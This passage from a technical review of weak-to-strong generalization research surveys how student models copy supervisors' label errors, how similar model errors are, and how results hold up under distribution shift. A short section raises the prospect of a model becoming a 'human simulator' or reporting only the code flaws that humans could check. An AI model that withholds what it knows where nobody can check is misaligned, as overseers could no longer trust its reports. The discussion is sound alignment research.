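Copying probably increases as training goes on. Burns and colleagues trained their reward-modelling students for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the students' accuracy often began to fall well before the end of that pass. When the gap was narrow, accuracy typically kept rising. The decline differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly and becomes less accurate on new ones.

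The students seem to have learned how the supervisor tends to err, and each new label gave them more evidence of this. They had not memorized particular examples, since they had trained on each one only once.

The researchers estimated the damage by comparing the final student with the same student at its best point in training, as measured against ground truth. Stopping there would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the best score on a noisy curve is partly luck. The corresponding reductions in error are smaller. In the invented example, where the gap is 20 points, 15 points of PGR equals 3 points of accuracy, which would reduce Student A's residual error from 22.1% to 19.1%.

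A developer without ground truth cannot use this stopping rule. The nearest substitute is to hold back some weakly labelled items and stop when the student agrees with them most. But this test counts copied supervisor errors as successes and corrected ones as failures, so it tends to prolong training after the student has begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping by ground truth gave a PGR about 10 points higher than stopping by weak labels. Li and Cai prove, for simplified students, that unlabelled data cannot close this gap in general. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, although training on the same supervisor helps in one and hurts in the other.

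If experts can label a small sample correctly, a developer could use it to choose when to stop training. But the sample would contain only items that experts can judge, and the best stopping point for those items may not be the best for items they can't judge.

With the confidence loss, it matters less when training stops. For wide gaps between student and supervisor on the language tasks, using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop raised PGR by about 15 points with naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

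Theoretical work mostly supports caution about long training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends avoiding excessive training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with abundant data, a student stopped early can fit all the correct training labels and none of the wrong ones. The paper adds that early stopping isn't always necessary, because with limited data a student that fits all the weak labels may do well or badly on new items.

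### Errors that the ceiling model also makes

When the student repeats a supervisor's error, the cause may be the supervisor's label or the difficulty of the item. If the ceiling model also gets the item wrong, the label is probably not the main cause.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) published the clearest breakdown of this kind so far for weak-to-strong students. They paired each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language datasets that Burns and colleagues had used, with the confidence loss for every student. They then sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had each answered correctly.

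The table below gives the student's average accuracy in each group. The group sizes are approximate, calculated from the average accuracies that Goel and colleagues report. The supervisor was right on 79.2% of items, the ceiling model on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%.

| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Approximate share of items | Student's accuracy | Type of student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
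| Right | Right | 76% | 97% | New |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% | New |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% | Copied |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% | Copied |

Multiplying the shares by the students' error rates gives copied errors on about 12% of items and new errors on about 4%. The estimate is rough because it combines averages over different datasets, and its total of 16% is slightly below the students' actual average error of 17.5%. Even so, copied errors outnumber new ones by about three to one.

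Of the 12 points of copied errors, between 9 and 10 fall on items that the ceiling model also gets wrong. Correct labels would not have fixed most of these, so imitation is a poor explanation for them. Only about 3 points are errors that the student shares with its supervisor and that the same model avoids when trained on correct labels. PGR treats the ceiling model's errors as beyond reach, so it is insensitive to most of the copied errors in this experiment. In deployment, those errors would count in full, and comparing the student with its supervisor would not reveal them.

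The second row shows another loss that PGR does not reflect. On about 3% of items the small supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, and the student matched the supervisor's correct answer on only 42% of them. Goel and colleagues conclude that the ceiling model's accuracy is not a true upper limit. A student that was right wherever either model was right would reach 89.2%, almost 3 points above the ceiling model.

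Chance affects which items fall in each group. When the researchers finetuned supervisors and ceiling models on a different random half of the correctly labelled data, 10 to 11% of their predictions changed. The 12% accuracy in the last row could be mostly due to chance, since changing a wrong answer on a yes-or-no task always makes it right. Two models trained in the same way can have almost the same accuracy but fail on different items, so one student's errors are an imperfect guide to the next student's.

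On items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students repeated the supervisor's wrong label 44% of the time in the training set but only 28% of the time in the test set. Goel and colleagues describe students as falling back on their initial tendencies on new items. A student that fits a wrong label in training therefore does not always make similar errors elsewhere.

Comparison with the ceiling model gives only indirect evidence of what causes the student's errors. Planting an error that the student would not otherwise make is a more direct test. *ErrOPD* (2026) does this to track how a single teacher error spreads in ordinary distillation.

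### Similarity before training and the gain from it

The same research team asked whether the overlap between two models' errors before weak-to-strong training predicts how much the student will gain. Raw agreement is a poor measure of overlap because accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on 82% of items.

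An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. In the invented example, chance would produce an overlap of 61.2% between supervisor and student. The two students have the same PGR, but Student A's overlap of 80.9% gives a score of 0.51, while Student B's overlap of 68.3% gives 0.18.

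Goel and colleagues' own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), makes two changes. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which matters when there are more than two options. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that give an answer 51% and 99% count as less alike than two that both give it 99%. To calculate observed agreement, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds the products, and averages the sums over items.

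The researchers used CAPA to compare the errors of each supervisor and the student before the student was trained on weak labels. They defined gain as the student's accuracy after this training minus its accuracy before, which is different from PGR. On average, students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. Students gained more on tasks where their initial errors were less similar to their supervisors' errors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

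Much of that correlation arises because students gain more when their supervisors are more accurate than they are, and such pairs also tend to be less alike. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35. It remained statistically significant but accounted for only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

Similarity also depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models. The 180 training runs are therefore closer to 15 independent observations than to 180, and some other property of the tasks could explain both the similarity and the gain. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

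The researchers' choice of supervisors further limits how widely the result applies. They left out three other weak models because, on some tasks, these were less accurate than the student was before training, and training on their labels made the student worse. It is therefore unclear how well similarity predicts the gain in such cases, which resemble a future in which models already outperform the people supervising them.

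Still, the idea behind the correlation is sensible. When a supervisor and a student make different errors, the supervisor can supply correct labels where the student would be wrong, and the student is better able to reject the supervisor's wrong labels. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore help the same student by different amounts. Li and Cai reach the same conclusion mathematically, but they have tested it only on synthetic data.

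### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors, even after the adjustment for chance. Question difficulty did not explain the trend, which was steeper among models trained to follow instructions.

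*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a different measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. That rate was higher for more accurate models, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

This can be consistent with the finding that larger students copy fewer errors, because the two studies made different comparisons. Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and made the student larger, which widened the gap in ability between them. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability with each other, at increasing levels of ability. A very capable student may share few errors with a very weak supervisor and many with a supervisor close to its own level. This creates a trade-off for weak-to-strong training,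 because a better supervisor provides more accurate labels but may also be wrong on more of the items where the student needs correcting.

Forecasting provides more evidence of shared errors, but it is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is inevitable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the gap may be partly due to different questions.

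Shared errors limit how much a developer can gain by adding another model as a checker. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Voting has a similar weakness. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A panel like that would approve many of the errors that a student and its supervisor share.

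## Experiments with deliberately planted label errors

Two supervisors can both be 70% accurate but mislabel entirely different items. Ordinary weak-to-strong experiments can't show how much this matters, because replacing one supervisor with another changes both the number of errors and their pattern. To separate these effects, researchers can plant the errors themselves, fixing how many labels are wrong and varying only which ones. If students trained on these labels differ by more than chance, the pattern of errors is the cause.

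Burns and colleagues ran two experiments with deliberately planted label errors, and a third in which they left the labels unchanged but made them trivially easy to predict. In all three, label accuracy was a poor predictor of the student's accuracy.

### Predictable errors and random errors

The first experiment used linear classifiers instead of whole language models. The researchers ran the SciQ science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, which gave them a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. They then trained the classifiers on these features. Each supervisor used only the first $k$ features, while the student used all of them. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the student could predict any supervisor's answers exactly, including its errors, by giving the extra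 features a weight of zero.

The supervisors trained on 10,000 items and labelled another 13,000 for the students. Even with the extra features, the students did not improve substantially on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

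For comparison, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the label set was as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set became substantially more accurate than its labels.

Random errors do less damage because they average out. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $q$, whatever the item, and $q$ is below one half. For an item $x$ with true answer $y$,

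$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 - q & \text{if } y = 1 \\ q & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

so the correct label is always the more likely one. A student that learns which label is more common for each kind of item will learn the truth, given enough data. If $q$ is 30%, the majority label among 11 similar items is correct about 92% of the time, and the figure rises with more items. Averaging does not help against a predictable supervisor, which may give all 11 items the same wrong label. This fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, which predicts little improvement when a student can fit its teacher's mistakes at no cost, as it could here.

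A third set of labels combined the two kinds of error. The researchers took labels from a classifier with 300 features and flipped some at random. The student was about as accurate as the 300-feature classifier, which suggests that it corrected the random flips but kept the classifier's own mistakes.

A student can therefore raise its PGR just by removing the planted noise. In an invented example, the classifier is 80% accurate and a random 20% of its labels are flipped. Some flips correct its mistakes, so 68% of the labels end up right. A student that removes all the noise gets back to 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, PGR measured from the accuracy of the labels is about 55%, although the student has corrected none of the classifier's own mistakes. Those mistakes are also more worrying for reliability than the random errors, because they recur whenever the same kind of input does.

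This is a very simplified setting, with one dataset and a student that uses the same features as its supervisor. A real student may be unable to reproduce a different language model's answers, so its supervisor's errors will usually fall between perfectly predictable and random.

### Six error patterns with the same error rate

The second experiment used full language models and the language datasets. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues kept the real weak supervisor's labels and made five artificial sets of labels with the same error rate.

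| Error pattern | Which labels are wrong | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong | The standard experiment |
| Random | A random selection | Pure noise |
| Longest prompts | The items with the most characters | A simple bias |
| Shortest prompts | The items with the fewest characters | A simple bias |
| Ceiling model unsure | The items on which the ceiling model is least confident | Errors on difficult items |
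| Ceiling model confidently right | The items it gets right with most confidence | An adversary's choice of errors |

PGR varied widely between these error patterns, and so did the benefit of methods meant to improve it. Students often learned the real supervisor's errors only later in training, but they learned errors on the longest prompts much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

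The length patterns show that the same label accuracy can lead to very different worst cases. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and a student fully learns that long prompts get the opposite answer. It will fail on nearly all of the longest 30% of prompts, including ones it could otherwise have answered correctly, and do well on the rest. A student trained on random errors has no such rule to learn, so its remaining mistakes will fall mainly on items it finds difficult.

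The two patterns based on the ceiling model's confidence are harder to reason about. If the student copies errors on items where the ceiling model has low confidence, PGR falls relatively little, because the ceiling model would have got many of those items wrong too. Errors on items that the ceiling model gets right with high confidence lower PGR the most if the student learns them, but these labels also contradict most strongly what the student has already learned.

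Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose error patterns, such as random noise, from which students generalize well. These patterns are very different from the errors people would make when supervising a superhuman model. Random label noise is therefore an easy test for a method to pass.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the third experiment, the researchers made the weak supervisor's answers as easy as possible to copy. Every prompt now included a remark in which the speaker gives an opinion on whether the answer is correct and asks what the model thinks. The opinion was always the weak supervisor's answer. The weak labels stayed the same, so a student could match nearly all of them by repeating the opinion.

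With naive finetuning, PGR fell from an average of about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108. If the supervisor were wrong on 40% of items and the ceiling model on 10%, the drop with the confidence loss would raise the student's error rate from 16% to 38.6%.

Results for the confidence loss vary widely because it still worked to some extent on several tasks. It may have failed on the others because the extra term gains weight too late. By then, the student may have learned to repeat the opinion in the prompt. If so, its confident predictions are the supervisor's answers, and the term reinforces them.

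This is an extreme case, because a student normally has to infer which label its supervisor would give. But it shows that a high PGR on a task can disappear even when label accuracy and the student's knowledge before training stay the same.

### Why the scores may not carry over to human supervisors

PGR depends on the supervisor, the student, the task and the training method. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating the supervisor's labels will generalize worse after naive finetuning. In Li and Cai's theory, even the best supervisor can differ from one student to another. A PGR measured with a small model's errors is therefore weak evidence about the PGR to expect with a human's errors, unless the two kinds of error are about equally hard for students to predict.

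They may not, because models trained on human writing may find human mistakes easier to predict. Burns and colleagues call this "imitation saliency". A model trained on human labels could then become a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would give even when it has the information to do better.

Training favours a student that reproduces the labellers' errors. Suppose people label 100,000 items and get 5% of them wrong. A student that always answers truthfully matches 95,000 labels, while one that perfectly predicts the labellers matches all 100,000. Training can still produce a truthful student if that behaviour is easier to learn, but pretraining on human writing gives a student practice at predicting the labellers as well as at the task.

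Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, provide some evidence on how well models predict people. They collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability language models gave to each one. In the Qwen family, newer generations of base models predicted people better. Further training to follow instructions or to reason made the predictions worse, and for instruction-following models the loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This loss is only partly reassuring, because weak-to-strong experiments usually start from base models, which predict people better.

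Training on human responses can also reverse the loss. A model called Centaur, finetuned on part of the data, improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations at predicting people's responses on tasks outside its training set. Human labels might teach a student model human tendencies that carry over to new items. But the responses in the dataset include correct answers and personal choices as well as mistakes, so the study does not measure how well a model would predict a rater's errors.

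Telling a model a participant's age, education and other characteristics barely changed how well it predicted that person. Models may therefore be better at predicting what people have in common than what sets one person apart. This would not help much with label errors, because mistakes that most labellers share do not average out, while those peculiar to one labeller behave more like random noise.

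In the standard experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so greater capability may protect against imitation. But those larger students knew more about the tasks without having had any special practice at predicting small models. A larger model supervised by people would probably be better both at the task and at predicting its supervisors, and the experiments don't show which improvement would have more effect on how many errors it copies.

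### Experiments with human labels

The cleanest test would be to have people and a small model label the same items with equal accuracy, then train identical student models on each set of labels. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar experiment in which third-grade children supervise the strongest models. More recent studies have tested parts of this comparison.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used small models and human workers under time pressure as supervisors. They expected both to make systematic errors, caused by faulty reasoning or social biases. The student models wrote full answers to maths problems, database queries and ordinary requests. When small models were the supervisors, students trained on their flawed example answers outperformed them but fell well short of the same model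 trained on correct examples.

When the supervisor's comparisons were also unreliable, the usual second stage of training, on comparisons between pairs of responses, added little or nothing and sometimes did harm. On the maths problems, it helped when the comparisons always favoured the better answer.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a tradeoff in how much training lets the model change. A model that can change a lot learns to exploit flaws in the comparisons, while one kept close to where it started can't unlearn the errors it picked up from the examples. Their alternative uses the comparisons to replace bad examples with better ones written by the student, then trains a new model on the improved set. In the human study, workers wrote the examples and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the alternative again did better than the usual second stage.

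The method that worked better with small-model supervisors also worked better with human supervisors, which is encouraging for research that uses small models as stand-ins for humans. But the study compared training methods and did not match the human and model labels for accuracy, so it can't show whether students recover as much of the gap when trained on human labels as on model labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) compared human labels with labels that a model produced for itself. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The task was to judge which of two chat responses was more helpful and harmless, with the majority vote of four people as the ground truth. A Llama 3 70B model reached 65.5% accuracy when trained on labels from single crowdworkers and 68.0% when trained on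 its own labels. The comparison can't show how much of this gap came from biases that the workers shared and how much from the noise of having only one worker per item.

The same researchers also trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model trained on production-grade human labels and the other using a reward model trained on the model's own labels. This time the two scored about the same on average. The assistant trained with human labels did better on maths and code, and the other did better on chat and safety.

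Another experiment used a task on which the models far surpass people, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were 60% accurate on the test items, while a model trained on correct labels reached 80.5% and one trained on its own labels reached 79.7%. Examples labelled by the annotators did not bring out the model's full ability. But the annotators labelled only 53.8% of the training examples correctly, barely better than guessing, so this failure reveals little about which kinds of error a student will copy.

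Another of their experiments did hold accuracy fixed, by comparing the model's own labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. The random errors did more harm, which at first looks like the reverse of the SciQ result.

The two results are compatible. Here the models learned from labelled examples in a prompt, which has room for perhaps 160 of them, whereas the SciQ students could average out the noise over 13,000 labels. The self-generated labels also came from the model that learned from them, so their errors were probably ones it would have made anyway, and copying them did little harm. How much an error pattern harms a student depends on how much data the student has and what it would have predicted without the labels, as well as on how predictable the errors are.

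### Planted biases and competing cues

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) compares the effects of obvious and subtle errors in GPT-4o's finetuning data. When only a small share of the data was correct, subtly wrong examples tended to leave the model less aligned than obviously wrong ones. This is a concern for human supervision because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. However, the paper's comparison measures misaligned behaviour in general, not recovery of a performance gap.

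An opinion in the prompt can mislead a model even when no label rewards agreeing with it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. None of the methods they tested used correct labels for this task, and most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Adding stray punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its grammatical tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

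The researchers suspect that the methods find whichever feature stands out most to the model, and that someone's agreement stands out more than punctuation. They did not test weak-to-strong methods, but they point out that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training resemble some of the techniques they did test. If a student's confident predictions follow a person's opinion rather than the truth, a confidence loss could strengthen that tendency.

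In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models on biased feedback. In one experiment, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on political texts, each written from one of four slanted perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. The opposing slants did not cancel out into balanced writing, and the model's rate of even-handed responses fell from 82.0% to 49.8%.

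To counter the bias, Harris and colleagues describe the evaluator's bias in each training prompt, then describe an unbiased evaluator when people use the model. This raised even-handedness to 64.8%, recovering a little under half of what was lost through the biased training. Mismatched descriptions brought no improvement, so the extra text alone did not cause the gain. The scores came from a Claude model closely related to the one that wrote the training texts, and the researchers treat them as only a rough indication.

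In the other experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was. After ordinary training, the model's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) was 47.9%, almost the same as before.

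This failure was close to inevitable. If the rewards were spread evenly over their range, accepting a wrong answer earned the same average reward as rejecting it, so training gave the model no incentive to use arithmetic it could presumably do. When each training prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, the model had the information to predict when accuracy would be rewarded. For evaluators described as not suggestible at all, the false-positive rate fell to 21.6% on average. The result varied greatly between training runs, and in three of the nine the model's original tendency to agree persisted.

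This remedy requires someone to notice the flaw and describe it. Burns and colleagues note that most research on biased training data also deals with known biases, whereas the bias in a weak supervisor's labels is unknown. People who know that confident claims sway them could still help a student correct for this weakness by describing it, even if they don't know which of their labels are wrong as a result.

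## Tests on hard cases, rare groups, shifted data and calibration

Supervisors tend to get easy items right and hard ones wrong, so their errors follow a pattern even when nobody introduces one deliberately. People are also least likely to notice a student's mistakes on hard items. Researchers have to score hard items separately because an average score can hide failures on them.

### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

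To separate the effect of difficulty from that of wrong labels, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy items only, with correct labels. This resembles people labeling only what they can judge reliably.

Chess puzzles on lichess.org have difficulty ratings. Each attempt at a puzzle counts as a game between the player and the puzzle, and both receive Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength. The researchers finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They then tested the models on all puzzles and, separately, on those rated 2000 or above.

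Over the whole test set, the finetuned models did well and beat the same models before finetuning, even when the training puzzles were capped at a rating of 800. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training range. On the hardest puzzles, the finetuned models only matched the models before finetuning or did slightly worse.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty, since they describe the whole sequence of moves while the model has to find only the first. Some puzzles that people find hard may be easy for a model. But these flaws would tend to blur the difference between easy and hard puzzles, so they probably don't explain the result.

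The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so the researchers used two substitutes. One was the size of the smallest model that consistently got an item right. They varied the difficulty of the training items while keeping the number of items and the test set the same. Even when every label was correct, accuracy generally fell as they excluded more of the hard items. Still, large models trained on easy items often did well.

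For the other substitute, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and the researchers turned many of these judgements into Elo ratings. Students trained on only the easiest 30% or 50% of items generalized very well. GPT-4's ratings matched other measures of difficulty more closely on maths problems than on some language tasks. It tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for small models.

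These results don't establish that models generalize from easy to hard items in language but not in chess, because the language scores are averages over test sets that include easy items. The chess models also did well on average, and their weakness appeared only when the researchers looked at the hardest puzzles separately.

### Behaviour where the supervisor cannot judge

Unlike the researchers, who knew the best move in every hard puzzle, people supervising a superhuman system would not know the right answers to its hardest tasks. Their labels would therefore not determine how the system behaves on those tasks.

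A student model trained to review code could learn to report every flaw it finds, or only the flaws a human reviewer could have found. On programs that people can judge, both behaviors match correct human labels perfectly, so training on those labels favors neither, and a PGR computed on those programs would be the same for both. Which one the model learns depends on what it tended to do before training and on how it generalizes.

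In the chess experiment, the finetuned models handled the hardest puzzles about as well as they had before finetuning, which suggests that earlier tendencies can persist. Goel and colleagues likewise described students as falling back on their initial tendencies on new items. Such persistence would be reassuring if a pretrained model already tended to report everything it found. But neither experiment gave a model an incentive to behave differently where nobody could check, so the results are evidence about skills that fail to carry over, not about concealment.

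### Rare groups and misleading cues

A test can also hide failures on inputs that are unusual but not especially difficult. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most of camels show deserts, so a classifier can score well by looking at the background, then fail on a cow in a desert. The background is a spurious cue, which usually goes with the right answer but does not determine it. Photographs that break the pattern form a minority group.

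Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examined how spurious cues pass from supervisor to student. They varied the share of minority examples in the correctly labelled data that trains the supervisor and, independently, in the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student.

The researchers used five pretrained image models in up to ten supervisor-student pairs, and trained only a final classifier on top of each model. Of the four datasets, Waterbirds pairs types of bird with backgrounds, BFFHQ pairs gender with age, ImageNet-9 pairs objects with backgrounds, and BG-COCO pairs cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes. Minority examples made up at most 5% of each dataset's original training data.

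Raising the share of minority examples in the students' data, an obvious remedy for a spurious cue, helped when the supervisor had trained on balanced data but hurt when it had trained on the original, imbalanced data. In the latter case, students beat their supervisors on all four datasets if their own data was equally imbalanced, but the gain shrank as that data became more balanced. The supervisor did not change, so the smaller gain means the students became less accurate.

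The paper's theory explains why. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ the share in the student's data and $\eta_t$ the share in the test. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of weak labels, and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. The part of each model's squared error that comes from the spurious cue is then proportional to

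$$\text{supervisor: } (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

with the same constant for both. A line fitted to data is most certain near the centre of that data, and the supervisor is similarly most accurate on the mix of backgrounds it trained on. The student can't reproduce the way the supervisor's answers change with the background, so it learns those answers averaged over the backgrounds in its own data. If its mix matches the supervisor's, this part of its error disappears.

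Suppose minority examples make up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The supervisor's term is then 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student averages out some of the noise in the supervisor's labels, which may offset its larger term. But if the groups differ enough, the student performs worse than its supervisor no matter how many weak labels it has.

To improve results when the two shares differ, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the items where it is most confident after the first round. The retraining uses the penalty $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy penalty, which grows without limit as $p$ falls toward 0. With a larger $q$, the penalty can't exceed $1/q$, so a wrong label to which the student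 gives a very low probability distorts training less.

| Dataset | Relative improvement in average accuracy | Relative improvement in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | No defined worst group |

These are relative improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a gain of 21.1% would raise a worst-group accuracy of 50% to about 61%. Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 combinations of models, datasets and minority shares.

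Part of the benefit came from removing minority examples. When the supervisor's data was imbalanced and the student's was balanced, keeping only confident items tended to remove these examples, which brought the student's mix closer to the supervisor's. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the items instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points. Students did better on the rare group after retraining on fewer examples of it, presumably because the supervisor had mislabelled many of them.

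The method is practical for training because it doesn't need group labels. But a developer would need those labels to measure worst-group accuracy and find out whether the method had worked. A rare group that nobody has thought of would not appear in the results.

### Supervisors working on unfamiliar data

The mismatch is greater when all the items a supervisor labels come from a source that wasn't in its training data, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on one kind of data, then had them label a second kind for the student. They trained and tested the student on this second kind.

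AlexNet supervised a DINO ViT-B/8 student, as in one of OpenAI's original image experiments. Naive finetuning worked well on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 versions of the photographs, each corrupted in a different way. The researchers also tested three datasets with naturally occurring shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW).

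| Accuracy | Supervisor | Naive student | RAVEN student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

RAVEN, the paper's own method, uses several supervisors trained from different random starting points. These supervisors vary much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The student first trains on items where all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts the student and the supervisors' weights in turn. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the method never used the correct labels. Reweighting can't correct an item that all the supervisors get wrong in the same way.

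Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved PGR on the shifted image datasets by 55% over the best competing ensemble method, an average accuracy gain of 1.8 points. On Camelyon17, the RAVEN student misclassified 26.3% of the slides, while the same model trained on correct labels misclassified 2.1%. The model was therefore capable of much greater accuracy than it reached with labels from a supervisor unfamiliar with the shifted data.

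Shifted data doesn't always make a student worse than its supervisor, and students did better on text tasks. The researchers trained supervisors on some people's Amazon reviews and had them label reviews by others. Naive students beat their supervisors in all three pairs of models, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. Students also did slightly better than their supervisors when the supervisors had trained on questions from Indian medical exams and labelled questions from American ones.

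### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In those experiments, the student's training data resembled the test data. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) included tests on data that differed from the training data, along with tests of fairness and privacy. A language model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. The researchers compared ordinary weak-to-strong training with two variants. In one, only the supervisor was trained with an added term that rewards the desired property, and in the other, both models were.

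For fairness, the models predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000, and the researchers measured the difference between the rates of positive predictions for men and women. In one robustness test, the models classified whether the sentiment was positive in sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. Another used inputs altered to cause mistakes. For privacy, the researchers gave a model the start of an email from its training data and measured how much of the rest it reproduced.

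They counted a property as carrying over if the student did better than the supervisor and the ceiling did better still:

| Property | Ordinary training | Added term for supervisor | Added term for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to changes of style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to altered inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

The results for fairness and robustness are mostly encouraging. With the added term for the supervisor, the student was 75% accurate on restyled sentences, compared with 72% for the supervisor. In the fairness and altered-input tests, the added terms lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.5%. But the result for altered inputs disappeared when the supervisor had 70 million parameters.

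The supervisor's privacy did not transfer to the student. When only the supervisor was trained with the added privacy term, it reproduced 14% of the text and the student reproduced 44%. Training the student with the term as well reduced the student's share to 26%. Weak labels can't protect the student's training data because the student memorizes that data itself, and larger models generally memorize more.

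The measures are also less demanding than their names may suggest. A model can make positive predictions at equal rates for men and women and still make more mistakes about one group. Accuracy on a fixed set of altered inputs is an average over known attacks, and an attacker who could experiment with the student might find others that work more often. To use the added terms, developers must also know in advance which property they want and how to express it as a formula.

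### Whether a student can flag its own errors

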